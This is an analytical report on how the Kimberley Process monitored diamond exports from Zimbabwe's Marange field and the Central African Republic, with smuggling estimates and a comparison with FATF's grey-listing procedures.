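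Partnership Africa Canada doubted that Zimbabwe's government, being so short of cash, still had its diamond stockpile, and wanted someone to count it. The organization put the stockpile at about 1.33 million carats, but the production and export figures in its own table leave only about 1.0 million carats unexported by the end of 2007. An auditor with access to the vault and the sales records could have established whether the stockpile existed and how large it was.

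### The bargain at Swakopmund

The mission gave the government preliminary findings within days and an interim report on 21 July. Global Witness noted that it shared its conclusions without first spending the usual two months or so consulting the host. Human Rights Watch (2009) called for immediate publication and suspension, but the decision had to wait for the November plenary in Swakopmund, Namibia.

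Israel and Canada pushed to suspend Zimbabwe, according to Human Rights Watch. South Africa, Namibia, Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Russia supported Zimbabwe and proposed technical help instead. Since the members needed consensus, they adopted a plan that Zimbabwe could accept.

The Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision* (2009), dated 5 November, endorsed the mission's finding of "credible indications of significant non-compliance". The attached Joint Work Plan required a Kimberley Process monitor, agreed on by both sides, to approve every shipment from Marange. The monitor would have unhindered access and would visit the sites at least once a month or when Zimbabwe invited him. An independent auditor was to account for the 2007–2009 stockpile by 1 March 2010, and a follow-up mission was due the same month. The plan also called for small-scale mining licences, tighter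 border controls and a record of diamonds seized by the police.

The plan listed "demilitarization" among its results but set no date for the army to leave. Soldiers would leave in phases as private investors took over parts of the field and hired their own guards, so a government that was slow to bring in investors could keep soldiers there indefinitely. Global Witness and its allies correctly objected that the plan mentioned neither the army's part in mining and smuggling nor the abuses.

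Still, the bargain was tougher than the lack of a suspension suggests. *Reap What You Sow* (2012), a Partnership Africa Canada report, calls it an export embargo on Marange. The members had required a monitor's signature for exports rather than banning them, but no monitor was yet in place, and the first approved sale came nine months later.

The restriction the members agreed covered only Marange. Crisis Group described this as an innovation, since the scheme's embargoes normally cover a whole country. River Ranch and Murowa could have continued to export, but Mpofu stopped all diamond exports until the end of August 2010.

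### The monitor's verdict

Zimbabwe rejected the first candidate for monitor, a British diamond dealer, according to Global Policy Forum. The scheme then appointed Abbey Chikane, the South African who had led the mission to the Republic of the Congo in 2004. He was to check that diamonds for export met the certification rules. Critics said his terms of reference were so narrow that he could not have stopped the abuses even if he had wanted to.

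Chikane first went to Marange in March 2010, four months after the plenary, and again in May. That was well short of monthly visits, although both sides could use the words "or upon invitation" as an excuse. In June he reported that Zimbabwe met the minimum requirements and could start exporting. According to Mines and Communities (2010), he also advised against removing the army because he feared small-scale miners would return. Global Witness (2010) said his report directly contradicted the organisation's own information about the field.

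The two sides were partly answering different questions. Chikane was assessing exports by two joint ventures, Mbada and Canadile, each half-owned by a state company. Crisis Group, citing Global Witness, said the army controlled about 90% of the field. A well-run sorting house at one of the company sites could meet the rules while soldiers smuggled diamonds from the rest of the field. The minimum requirements apply to the whole country, so a finding about two mines could not show that Zimbabwe complied.

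Zimbabwe also punished someone for talking to the monitor. In early June police arrested Farai Maguwu, who ran a local research organisation, for allegedly giving Chikane false information about Marange. They held him until 12 July, and prosecutors dropped the charges only in October. His treatment could have deterred others from speaking to inspectors.

### Who could export, and when

Between November 2009 and November 2011 the position on exports kept changing:

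| Date | Decision or announcement | Practical effect on Marange exports |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009, Swakopmund | The plenary requires a monitor to certify each shipment | No approved sales for nine months |
| June 2010, Tel Aviv | Chikane recommends resumption, but members disagree | The stop continues |
| July 2010, St Petersburg | Members allow two supervised sales and plan another review | Zimbabwe sells at least 1.3 million carats in August and September |
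| March 2011 | The chair authorises exports by two ventures | Members dispute whether the exports are legal |
| June 2011, Kinshasa | The chair again endorses exports | The dispute continues |
| November 2011, Kinshasa | The plenary agrees on exports | Two ventures can export at once, others after inspection |

In Tel Aviv, most African members, India, China and Russia wanted to lift the restriction, but the United States, Canada and Australia refused. Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos* warned that the scheme would lose its legitimacy unless it suspended Zimbabwe or kept the restriction on Marange. The opponents gave way in July after the Movement for Democratic Change, the former opposition party now sharing power with President Robert Mugabe's ZANU-PF, argued that Zimbabwe needed the money.

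At the first auction, on 11 August, buyers paid an estimated $46 million for 900,000 carats, or about $51 a carat. The government received $30 million. One company from Surat, the centre of India's diamond industry, bought 83% of the stones. Buyers took at least 400,000 carats at the second auction, in September. In October two European banks said they would not finance trade in Zimbabwean diamonds, but by then the government knew it could find buyers elsewhere.

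A new review mission was in the country when the first auction took place on 11 August. The day before, one of its teams used a small aircraft to guide colleagues on the ground, according to Golan (2010). This was much more useful than the 2007 flight because people on the ground could check what the crew had seen. A draft press release reported no evidence of recent abuses and a considerable drop in smuggling, but the mission shelved it after some members objected.

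Ian Smillie, who had coordinated Partnership Africa Canada's research, gave a very different account in JCK. He said that secret police had followed the mission everywhere, that there was plenty of evidence of illicit diamonds, and that the audit of the old stockpile was by then five months overdue. A mission followed by secret police could not learn much from villagers' silence, and without the audit nobody knew what had happened to the diamonds from the worst years. Conditions at the company mines may well have improved, as the draft release claimed.

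In March 2011 the new chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, authorised Mbada and Canadile to export immediately. JCK's *The Kimberley Process at War With Itself* published his notice, which excluded the 2007–2009 stockpile. If the monitoring group failed to reach consensus on a wider decision, exports would continue until the members adopted one. Members of the group told JCK that they had not known the notice was coming.

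That clause reversed the effect of a veto. Because decisions required consensus, the side that was content with the outcome if talks failed had the advantage. Under the 2009 plan, Marange could not export without approval, so a few governments could maintain the restriction by withholding agreement. Under Yamba's notice, exports would continue unless everyone agreed on something else, so Zimbabwe's supporters could keep them going by withholding theirs.

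Yamba tried again in June, after a meeting in Kinshasa. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Yamba Statement Approves Zimbabwe's Rough Export* quotes his notice endorsing exports by Mbada and Marange Resources, the state company that had been Canadile's partner. JCK reported the United States' reply that members had not reached consensus on his text and that exports should not proceed until they agreed on one. In practice, each importing government had to decide for itself whether to accept a Marange certificate.

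The November plenary, also in Kinshasa, ended the dispute. The two ventures could export immediately. Other mines in Marange had to wait until a monitoring team with full access had verified them, according to Diamond World, and the team was to inspect Anjin, a Chinese-Zimbabwean venture, within 14 days. Sources quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kimberley Process Clears Zimbabwe Diamonds for Export* said the United States might become deputy chair under the deal. That may help explain why it accepted the exports, though it doesn't prove that it did so in exchange for the post.

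During verification visits on 9–10 December and 5–8 January, the Kimberley Process team examined another company's mine and its sorting house in Harare, and traced the diamonds' chain of custody, the record of who held them at each stage. It also visited the area where the government was resettling villagers. Global Witness and other groups complained that the Kinshasa deal had removed any meaningful link between the work plan and exports. That criticism was fair for the two ventures already cleared, but the other mines still had to pass an inspection before they could sell anything.

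### What the rules covered

Zimbabwe's main defence was that Marange diamonds weren't conflict diamonds. As the 2009 team began its work, the mining secretary, Thankful Musukutwa, said that the scheme's definition of the term concerned rebels and that Zimbabwe had none, according to AFP's *Zimbabwe Denies Marange Diamonds Allegations* (2009). Russia made the same argument at Swakopmund.

He was right about the definition, and Human Rights Watch conceded the point. Partnership Africa Canada replied that the core document's preamble mentions "systematic and gross human rights violations", but the full phrase refers to violations in conflicts that the diamond trade fuels. According to International Mining (2009), the campaigners also proposed adding a human rights clause to the preamble, which suggests that the existing text did not cover killings by a government's own soldiers.

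The members could have suspended Zimbabwe without calling Marange's stones conflict diamonds. Under the minimum requirements, every export of rough diamonds needs a certificate, whoever mined them. The 2009 team found that diamonds were leaving without certificates, with help from parts of the state. Human Rights Watch also had evidence that the central bank had bought stones from unlicensed diggers since 2006, which left officials with no reliable record of where the stones came from.

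Zimbabwe acknowledged its non-compliance in writing, which the work plan lists as already done, and so gave up a possible defence of its weak controls. The core document requires controls designed to keep *conflict* diamonds out of shipments, and a country with no rebels might claim it had none to keep out. That reading doesn't excuse exports without certificates.

Crisis Group thought the scheme had no legal basis for banning Marange's exports and depended on Zimbabwe's agreement. This seems too generous to Zimbabwe. When the members removed the Republic of the Congo in 2004, nobody had to prove that rebels had mined its diamonds. Governments could have stopped accepting Zimbabwe's certificates in the same way.

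Zimbabwe's supporters had a better argument about the future, which was that the country could meet the minimum requirements with technical help. The requirements do allow a country to fix its controls. That was a reason to plan for Zimbabwe's return, and it was compatible with suspension. The 2009 team had proposed a suspension that would end as soon as another team found compliance, and Global Witness had asked before the plenary for suspension together with close engagement.

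The case for supervised exports was more practical. Crisis Group argued that the scheme could inspect Marange only while Zimbabwe agreed to participate. Esau also reasonably argued in March 2009 that suspension wouldn't stop smuggling, since so much of the output was already going to Mozambique without certificates. His argument weakened as the joint ventures grew. A government that earned $30 million from one approved auction would lose revenue if it were excluded, and members could approve sales in return for better behaviour. For instance, they might have obtained the overdue audit by refusing the second sale until someone completed it.

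By then, excluding Zimbabwe would also have hurt the other members more. Zimbabwe produced 10% of the world's diamonds by weight in 2012, according to the KP Civil Society Coalition, and Indian firms in particular wanted the stones.

### Access, scope and willingness

Better access would have helped most in 2007. A team on the ground could have asked to see the stockpile and talked to the people who had dug the diamonds, but it could not have found killings that were still 17 months away. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Kimberley Process and the Chiadzwa Diamonds in Zimbabwe* describes the scheme as reactive by design and says it stepped in only when the situation was already out of control. By 2009 access to the mines was adequate. Access to witnesses was less secure, as Maguwu's arrest showed a year later, because a promise of unhindered site visits does not protect informants after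 the inspectors leave.

In 2009 the smuggling alone was enough to justify suspension, so the scope of the rules mattered less than the argument about definitions suggests. It mattered more as controls improved. If every stone from a company mine had had a proper record and a certificate by late 2011, the government would have met the requirements for those stones, whatever its soldiers had done to clear the land and whoever received the profits. Global Witness' *Return of the blood diamond* (2010) argued that ZANU-PF's political and military elite was using opaque joint ventures to capture the diamond wealth, but an inspector who checked only certificates and custody records would have had no reason to object.

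Zimbabwe was not suspended at Swakopmund because several members preferred to keep it in. The members had a strong report from their own inspectors and an admission from Zimbabwe's government, and they had removed a country on similar grounds before. A wider definition would have made the position of those several governments harder to defend in public, but they could still have blocked a suspension, and they could have blocked the wider definition too.

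### Global Witness leaves

According to the Kimberley Process, Global Witness helped to found the Working Group on Monitoring in 2003. It left the scheme in December 2011, a month after the Kinshasa plenary, which campaign groups had boycotted. It cited the scheme's failures over rebel diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela's open breaches of the rules, and violence and corruption in Zimbabwe. It said most consumers still couldn't be sure where their diamonds came from, nearly nine years after the scheme began.

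Two of those three complaints concerned conduct that the rules already covered. In 2009 Global Witness and its allies said that the scheme had all the tools it needed but was failing to deal with non-compliance. They also asked for much better monitoring, including figures from cutting and polishing centres. The Zimbabwe case gave them good reason to doubt that better monitoring would be enough, because the members received a thorough inspection report and did not follow its main recommendation.

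When Global Witness left the Kimberley Process, it lost its place in the group that organises inspections, while Zimbabwe joined that group in 2012. Partnership Africa Canada stayed and was still taking part in the group's calls in 2013. Global Witness continued to investigate from outside. Its *An Inside Job* followed Marange's money to Dubai, Hong Kong and anonymous companies in Mauritius and the British Virgin Islands, and reported that Zimbabwe's diamonds were trading freely with the Kimberley Process's approval.

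## Central African Republic, 2013 to 2024: monitoring a partial export ban

The members stopped all diamond exports from the Central African Republic (CAR) in 2013, whereas in Zimbabwe they restricted exports from only one field. They then let CAR's exports resume district by district and checked each parcel of legal exports. These checks were much closer than a routine review, but most of the country's diamonds probably still left illegally.

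### The suspension and the first leaks

The CAR fitted the scheme's narrow definition of conflict diamonds much better than Zimbabwe did. In March 2013 the rebel coalition Séléka seized the capital, Bangui, and its commanders moved into the diamond trade. On 23 May the members temporarily banned the country's imports and exports of rough diamonds. According to the Antwerp trade body AWDC's *Kimberley Process Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic (Temporary Suspension)*, they judged that the country couldn't meet the minimum requirements and that conditions there made extra checks unfeasible.

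In 2003, after a similar coup brought François Bozizé to power, Kimberley Process members suspended the CAR for two months, then readmitted it on his assurance that he would keep conflict diamonds out of the export trade. *A blunt tool for a delicate task* (Beevor, 2024), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that rebels then went on profiting from diamond mines in the north-east, while diamonds from all over the country left without restriction.

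The 2013 ban didn't stop diamond mining. The UN Panel of Experts (2014), which investigates breaches of UN sanctions on the CAR, reported that buying houses in Bangui kept buying and storing diamonds from every area. These companies buy from miners and local collectors. Many collectors had fled militia violence in the west and were doing business from Cameroon.

In May 2014 Belgian authorities seized 6,634 carats of diamonds in Antwerp. The parcel had come through Kinshasa and Dubai, and its Kimberley certificate listed the DRC as the origin. The buyer was Kardiam, the Belgian branch of Badica, one of the CAR's best-connected buying houses. Global Witness (2014) reported that the scheme's diamond experts thought it highly probable that the stones came from the CAR.

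### One parcel from Berbérati

In June 2015 the members agreed to let exports restart from "compliant zones", under the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds* (2015). An annex, the *Operational Framework for Resumption of Exports of Rough Diamonds*, set out the procedure. Suppose a buyer wanted to export a parcel of diamonds from Berbérati, a town in the south-west, in 2017.

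Before the zone could export diamonds, a committee of officials, industry and local civil society in Bangui had to show that the state controlled the sub-prefecture (a local administrative district), that no armed group was systematically interfering in the diamond trade, and that people and goods could move freely. The government also had to have its own monitoring in place. A Kimberley Process monitoring team, drawn from governments, industry and civil society, then accepted or rejected the proposal. If the two bodies disagreed, the zone stayed closed, and once it was open, either could close it alone. As with the 2009 plan for Marange, a deadlock favored whoever wanted exports to stop.

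When the diamonds changed hands, regional mining officials had to register and verify a special sales slip for the zone. They photographed all the stones and put them in a tamper-resistant bag, which the anti-fraud police escorted to Bangui. The buying house had to keep original records of its purchases, stocks and exports. It could also buy stones from closed zones, but had to store them separately and could not export them. Officials were supposed to make spot checks on everyone's stocks. Every six months, the government sent the team the mines' coordinates and figures for production, sales and stocks.

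The framework has no valuation step. Every Kimberley certificate states a value, so someone in Bangui still had to set one, but the monitoring team's instructions covered only the size and quality of the stones, the photographs and the paperwork. An independent valuation would have given the team a price per carat to compare with earlier parcels from the same district.

The team instead compared each parcel with the zone's "footprint", the mix of sizes, colours and clarity that its mines usually produce. If one stone in ten from Berbérati normally weighed more than a carat but one in three did in a parcel, the team would have reason to ask where the large stones came from. But a dealer who knew the footprint could add eastern stones that matched it.

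Finally, the team examined the proposed exports each month, and the government could issue a certificate only after the team approved. The first legal exports since the ban left in mid-2016, after Berbérati became the first compliant zone. The European Commission had already changed its regulation to accept them, according to Diamond World. National Jeweler's *Diamond Exports to Resume from 3 More Areas of CAR* (2016) reported that team members then visited Boda, Carnot and Nola, and that the scheme cleared all three that summer. By December 2019 there were eight zones, all in the south-west.

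The procedure was weakest before the bag was sealed. Beevor's sources feared that buyers would mix in stones from closed zones at that stage, and a former UN panel member told her that certain officials in Bangui had periodically encouraged it. Inspecting the buying houses' stocks might have exposed this. But Kimberley Process sources said that either the inspections didn't happen or nobody shared the findings with the scheme, according to Rough & Polished's *Failed embargo, new crises* (2025), which summarises research by the International Peace Information Service (IPIS) in Antwerp.

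### What closer monitoring cost

A routine review team visits at most once every five years, stays about a week and works mostly from national figures. The CAR monitoring team examined evidence on individual parcels every month and could stop them before export. It could also draw on the UN panel's work. The CAR's government hadn't chosen the panel's investigators, and the panel didn't need the members' consensus for its findings.

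The extra scrutiny slowed legal trade. The monitoring team was short of resources, and Beevor found that parcels sometimes waited one to three months for inspection and export. Buying houses couldn't spend the money tied up in waiting parcels, so many sent only some of their diamonds through the legal system.

In November 2019 the members replaced approval before export with checks afterwards, as a one-year experiment meant to raise legal exports. The government could now issue certificates for the eight zones whenever it liked and would send the team its records monthly. The team would match each certificate with a confirmation from the importing country, which shows only that a parcel arrived. The World Diamond Council acknowledged in its notice to traders, *Steps you need to take due to the restructuring by Kimberley Process* (2019), that the change moved some of the work of verifying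 origin to the trading centres.

A civil society expert who had served on the team told Beevor that the photographs were often too poor to help establish where the stones came from, and that the photographs and paperwork often arrived several months late, after traders had dispersed the stones. The experiment was meant to last one year but was still running in 2024.

### Legal exports and estimates of smuggling

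| Year | Legal exports (carats) | Share of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 365,917 | 100% |
| 2016 | 10,653 | 3% |
| 2020 | 50,410 | 14% |
| 2022 | 115,607 | 32% |
| 2024, to mid-December | 112,807 | 31% |

The first two figures are Beevor's. The others come from the UN Panel of Experts' *Midterm report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2745 (2024)* (2025), which used the mining ministry's statistics. Beevor gives a slightly higher total for 2022. Rough & Polished reports that exports after 2019 stayed below 25% of their pre-embargo level, so IPIS presumably measured them against a higher baseline than the 2012 level.

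According to Rough & Polished, the compliant zones had historically supplied 65–75% of the country's diamonds by volume. If production there had returned to normal and been exported legally, they would have exported roughly 240,000 to 275,000 carats a year. Even in 2022, the best year, the total was less than half of that.

Smuggled diamonds are not officially weighed, so every estimate of smuggling is indirect. The UN Panel of Experts (2014) estimated that 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, were smuggled in roughly the first 17 months of the ban. The panel's summary gives only these totals, which imply a price of $171 a carat. Legal exports in 2012 averaged $167 a carat, based on figures in Africa Confidential's *Diamonds fund rebels* (2014). The panel seems to have valued the smuggled stones at roughly the old legal price, which probably overstates what the smugglers received.

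Beevor cites estimates of $183 million to $240 million for 2016 to 2020 without explaining the method. Over five years, at the 2012 price, that would be about 220,000 to 290,000 carats a year, at least four times the legal trade in 2020. If Central African stones were selling at a discount, the weight would be higher.

Sources including government officials told the UN panel in 2024 that possibly as much as 90% of the country's gold and diamonds left illegally. In a report that draws on interviews with miners, traders, officials and others, IPIS estimates that up to 95% of diamonds were smuggled during the embargo. A civil society expert told Beevor that only 10–20% of diamonds were smuggled before 2013.

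These percentages don't fit together well. If smugglers took 90% of the diamonds in 2024, the 112,807 carats exported legally were a tenth of production, so the total was about 1.1 million carats. Even with 20% smuggled, production in 2012 was only about 460,000 carats. Production is unlikely to have more than doubled since then, because miners told IPIS that it never fully recovered in the compliant zones.

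One explanation is that the 90% figure is mostly about gold. Another is that smuggling before the ban was much worse than Beevor's interviewees thought. Worldcrunch's *How Diamond Smuggling Drives Central African Religious War* says smugglers were already taking most of the stones in 2012. If production in 2024 was about 460,000 carats, the smuggled share would be roughly 75%, which is still a very poor result for a system that checks parcels monthly.

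### What inspectors needed to know about the neighbours

Most smuggled stones go through a neighbouring country. Some observers estimate that up to 90% of the diamonds and gold smuggled out of the CAR pass through Cameroon, according to Beevor. A former UN panel member told her that sellers in the west typically take 10–20% of their stones to the official office in Bangui and sell the rest across the border. Diamonds from Sam Ouandja, in the north-east, often go to Nyala in Sudan. Other stones leave through the DRC or the Republic of the Congo, or by air. In a 2021 case, Portuguese peacekeepers carried diamonds from Bangui to Lisbon on unsearched military aircraft.

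Cameroon, the DRC and the Republic of the Congo all mine diamonds, so an official there can certify a Central African stone as local. Smugglers have obtained such certificates, but Beevor says they more often take stones without certificates to Dubai, where dealers can hide them in mixed parcels, or to India for cutting.

To catch this, inspectors needed to know how many carats Cameroon's own mines could produce, what those stones looked like, and which buyers had moved to its border towns. They also needed the records behind Cameroon's certificates. A jump in Cameroon's exports without an increase in mining would have been a warning sign, but the team checking parcels from Bangui wouldn't have seen it.

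In the *Administrative Decision on ensuring that diamonds from the Central African Republic* (2014), Kimberley Process members asked for an assessment of how much the CAR was producing and for technical help for its diamond-producing neighbours. They also asked any country that received a suspicious shipment to report it and send photographs to the scheme's diamond experts, and asked trading centres to seize Central African stones.

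But these were requests, and the mandatory parcel checks of 2015 applied only to the CAR's legal exports. The members therefore looked most closely at diamonds whose owners had volunteered them for inspection. A stone that crossed into Cameroon faced only Cameroon's ordinary controls. The members could have asked Cameroon to send photographs of its parcels to the same team, but Cameroon would have had to agree under the consensus rule.

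Late in 2024, collectors in Garoua-Boulaï, a Cameroonian border town, told the UN panel that they had received far fewer diamonds and much less gold from the CAR over the previous two years. Smuggling may have fallen, or smugglers may have changed routes. Inspectors would need good records from several neighbouring countries to know which.

### Did the ban fuel smuggling and violence?

At the November 2024 plenary, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition said the embargo had fuelled a vast black market that financed crime, terrorism and rebellion and entrenched violence and poverty. Its statement, *Without real, transformative change, KP reform cycle risks joining long list*, argued that the scheme should lift the embargo if it had no better response. The coalition also asked for measures against corruption and smuggling, and support for small-scale miners, with or without the Kimberley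 Process.

The ban very probably increased smuggling. A miner can work for months without finding a diamond, so someone has to pay for food and tools in the meantime. Before 2013 that person was usually a trader connected to a buying house. Beevor found that when legal demand collapsed, these traders had less money to invest, and smugglers began buying directly from the miners. She says smugglers could offer higher prices because they hadn't paid for the digging, while IPIS says miners received less because traders charged them for the risk. Both could be true in different places.

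However, the war drove many of the same traders, who were Muslim, into Cameroon. The coup and the ban came two months apart, so comparing smuggling before and after 2013 can't separate their effects. A total ban also turns exports that would otherwise have been legal into smuggling.

The partial reopening is a better test of whether the ban was the main obstacle. If it was, clearing districts that once supplied most of the country's diamonds should have brought back much of the legal trade. Yet exports between 2016 and 2019 never exceeded 15% of their earlier level, partly because the war had done damage that export approval couldn't repair. The inspection delays may also explain some of the shortfall, since exports more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, after the members stopped requiring approval in advance. But that rise may have had other causes, since the pandemic had depressed demand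 in 2020 and the army retook much of the country in 2021, with help from Rwandan troops and the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

The claim that the ban made armed groups more violent is weaker. IPIS found that mining surged in some rebel-held areas, such as Sam Ouandja, as armed groups tried to make up lost revenue. But it also concluded that conflict financing through diamonds declined, mainly because of the offensive and because the embargo accelerated a move into gold. Rebels could tax gold miners too, and a former UN panel member told Beevor that armed groups' total income had probably shifted rather than fallen. That is good evidence that the ban failed to deprive the rebels of income, but it doesn't show that the ban made them more violent. The Coalition's best support comes from Boda, where Muslim miners returned and worked peacefully alongside Christians after the partial reopening.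 IPIS thinks the reopening arguably helped.

There was a serious case for the restrictions. In 2014 diamond traders were paying both Séléka rebels and the opposing militias for protection and access to the fields, according to Mining Weekly's *Central African Republic new ‘blood diamonds’ hub*. Buying houses in Bangui bought from every area, so without a ban the government would probably have certified those stones, as it had under Bozizé. The risk discount that hurt miners presumably also reduced what rebels earned from selling stones. The Enough Project, an American campaign group, opposed reopening the trade until armed groups had left the mines, peacekeepers or gendarmes controlled the diamond markets, and companies could trace their stones.

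The ban also made it easier to pursue individual companies. The Antwerp seizure led the UN to sanction Badica and Kardiam in August 2015. According to Beevor, Badica then agreed to more due diligence training and drew up plans for better compliance, and the UN lifted the sanctions in 2021. Former panel members told her that other companies had bought from armed groups too, but only Badica's case met the standard of proof.

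The Coalition's strongest objection was that little accompanied the ban. The Kimberley Process has no budget for helping a suspended country. The United States and the European Union paid for programmes to improve mining governance, but controversy over Wagner stalled them, according to IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*. Beevor suggests that companies or donors could have temporarily bought diamonds in closed zones where this didn't finance armed groups, since the scheme banned exports but not purchases.

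Such a programme would also have kept records. When traders move from licensed buying houses to border towns, officials lose the traders' sales slips, stock lists and export figures, so exclusion can leave members knowing less about a country than before. In the CAR, the UN panel replaced some of this lost information, but it was far better at tracing particular parcels and routes than at measuring the whole trade.

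### Readmission

Russia first put lifting the embargo on the agenda when it chaired the scheme in 2020–2021. Bin Sulayem, who chaired the scheme for the UAE, visited the CAR in February 2024 and pressed for a review mission, which members had planned since 2019 but postponed for security reasons. A team led by South Africa carried out the mission from 9 to 15 September.

The UN panel lists 16 team members: four from Russia, three from South Africa, two each from Cameroon, the Republic of the Congo, the World Diamond Council and the Civil Society Coalition, and one from the African Diamond Producers Association. Representatives of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Angola were unable to join. If the usual limit of two people per Participant applied, Russia sent twice its share. Russia also had an obvious interest in the result, because Wagner was fighting for the government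 and competing for control of mines. The experts from Cameroon and the Republic of the Congo probably knew the smuggling routes well, but any finding about leakage would also have reflected on their own countries' controls.

The mission found that the CAR met the minimum requirements, World Diamond Council president Feriel Zerouki said in JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*. On 15 November the members lifted all remaining restrictions. The Coalition endorsed the decision, though some of its members saw it as evidence that the scheme had failed.

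The UN panel found that armed groups had been losing their hold on gold and diamond mines since 2021, which supports part of the case for reopening. But the anti-fraud police, who were supposed to escort parcels from compliant zones, weren't operational in several mining areas, including Bria and Ndélé, because of armed groups or continuing military operations. Those areas could hardly have passed the 2015 test. The members opened the whole country anyway, although they could have cleared only the newly secure districts. According to IPIS, the only condition was that the CAR report its progress at the two Kimberley Process meetings in 2025.

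The second of those meetings, the Dubai plenary, ended without a communiqué, which might have informed the public of that progress. The UN panel's report appeared in June 2025 but covers events only up to December 2024. IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, also from June 2025, mainly assesses the embargo and warns about what might follow.

IPIS worries most that a rise in legal exports would be hard to interpret. Exports would grow if miners stopped smuggling, but also if dealers brought in foreign stones to certify them as Central African. IPIS's example is Russian diamonds, which the G7 countries have sanctioned. Falling supplies in Cameroon's border towns would point to less smuggling, while exports beyond what the CAR's mines could produce would point to laundering.

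A new mining code will complicate the comparison by requiring collectors and cooperatives to sell to a state company, GEMINCA, from 2026. Officials told the UN panel that this monopoly would make diamonds easier to trace. It could raise recorded sales even if readmission had no effect, and it gives miners who dislike the state's price a new reason to sell in Cameroon.

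## Financial Action Task Force and nuclear safeguards: two stronger monitoring systems

In the Central African Republic, some of the best evidence came from UN investigators whom neither the government nor the Kimberley Process members had chosen. Two other international bodies regularly produce findings that governments dislike. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Like the Kimberley Process, it relies on peer review, so it is a fair test of whether governments will write reports that damage one another's interests. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs its own inspectors, who measure nuclear material themselves.

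### How FATF evaluates a country

FATF's assessors rate each country on technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, they check whether the country has enacted what each of FATF's 40 Recommendations requires, and rate it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each one. For effectiveness, they rate the country's results from high to low in 11 areas, such as the prosecution of money launderers. A country that passed a model law and never used it would get good technical ratings and poor effectiveness ratings. When the Kimberley Process admitted its first members, it checked only their laws.

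FATF (2024) sets out the procedures for the current round of evaluations, which began in 2024. FATF amended them in June 2026, so some details may have changed. The country being evaluated has to demonstrate that its system works, and it submits its laws and risk assessments at least seven months before the visit. FATF also asks other governments whether the country has helped their investigators. The assessment team sends the country a first draft of its legal analysis about five months before the visit and a second draft, with provisional ratings, about three months before. The team can then spend most of the visit assessing how well the system works in practice.

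A FATF team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. They come mainly from member governments and must pass a training course, and FATF's permanent staff support them. A typical visit lasts 13 to 16 working days, which adds up to 65 to 96 person-days in the country, compared with 25 for a Kimberley team of five that stays for a working week. FATF's assessors can also ask to meet banks and other private bodies without an official in the room.

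They see less of the country than you would expect from those numbers, because the procedures recommend holding meetings in one place to save travelling time. This matters less than it did for the Kimberley team in Guinea, which needed to see the diggings, because much of the evidence on money laundering is in files.

After the visit, the country comments on two drafts. Three reviewers, none from the assessors' countries, check the second draft but cannot change it. At least 29 weeks after the visit, FATF's plenary discusses the disputed points and adopts the report, which FATF then publishes. The deliberations and the country's confidential submissions stay private, so FATF can publish its conclusions and still protect the frank discussion that defenders of closed Kimberley reports worry about losing.

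FATF also requires its members to supply their share of assessors, and it plans to charge those that have fallen short by June 2031. The Kimberley Process depends on volunteers.

FATF doesn't visit its members more often than the Kimberley Process does, though. The current round is meant to take six years, and earlier rounds took ten on average, according to FATF (2022). The five-year limit on Kimberley visits is stricter on paper. FATF's advantage is in the consequences of a poor report.

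### From ratings to the grey list

Every evaluated country gets follow-up, and countries with weaker ratings get more of it. FATF (2022) gives governments three years to fix the problems in a report, after which they automatically face further measures. The weakest cases go to a separate body, the International Co-operation Review Group. The plenary refers a country there if any one of these conditions holds:

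- at least 15 of its 40 technical ratings are partially compliant or non-compliant;
- at least three of six core Recommendations have such ratings (the six include making money laundering a crime, checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious transactions);
- effectiveness is low or moderate in at least nine of the 11 areas, and low in at least two;
- effectiveness is low in at least six areas.

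A country with five low ratings and four moderate ones would meet the third condition, even if its laws were perfect. Nobody has to accuse it, because the members agreed on the numerical rule before they knew which countries would meet it. The Kimberley members had no such rule when they decided what to do about Zimbabwe.

Referral usually starts a 12-month observation period. Regional panels of experts, called Joint Groups, then judge whether the country has dealt with its main problems. If a panel can't agree that it has, it writes a new action plan with deadlines and asks the government for a high-level political commitment. When the plenary adopts the plan, FATF publicly names the country as a jurisdiction "under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. If the government refuses to commit or makes too little progress, FATF can ask members to make their banks apply extra checks,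 and later call for countermeasures.

FATF decides by consensus too, but a country already under review stays under review if members can't agree, so a friendly government cannot get it released by objecting. However, FATF requires consensus for every public statement, so a country with determined allies might still avoid being named in the first place.

Refusing to cooperate doesn't help a government much either. If it misses its deadlines, the assessors can finish the report with whatever information they have. A country that stays out of both FATF and its regional bodies, or won't allow timely publication of its report, becomes subject to review for that reason alone. Under FATF's rules, conduct like Venezuela's in the Kimberley Process would itself have been grounds for action.

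### Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list, 2024 to 2026

FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list on 25 October 2024. The government agreed to an action plan that covered bank supervision, information sharing, criminal investigations and enforcement. *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that FATF judged the plan substantially complete on 19 June 2026, which allowed a team to visit. Such a team has at least five members, normally stays two days, and meets officials, private firms and a minister to confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last. FATF removed Côte d'Ivoire from the list on 30 October 2026, along with Bulgaria, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

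Grey-listing may lead foreign banks to examine the country's transactions more closely, which makes them slower and more expensive. It did not cut the country off from anything, and US rules don't require banks to apply enhanced checks to every customer connected with a listed country, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains. Each bank decides for itself how closely to look, so no government can veto the extra checks.

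It's hard to say how much the list contributed. Côte d'Ivoire had other reasons to want cleaner banks, and allAfrica warned that removal from the list didn't guarantee cheaper loans or more investment. Still, the government spent two years carrying out a plan that other governments had approved and checked, with a deadline and a visible reward for doing so.

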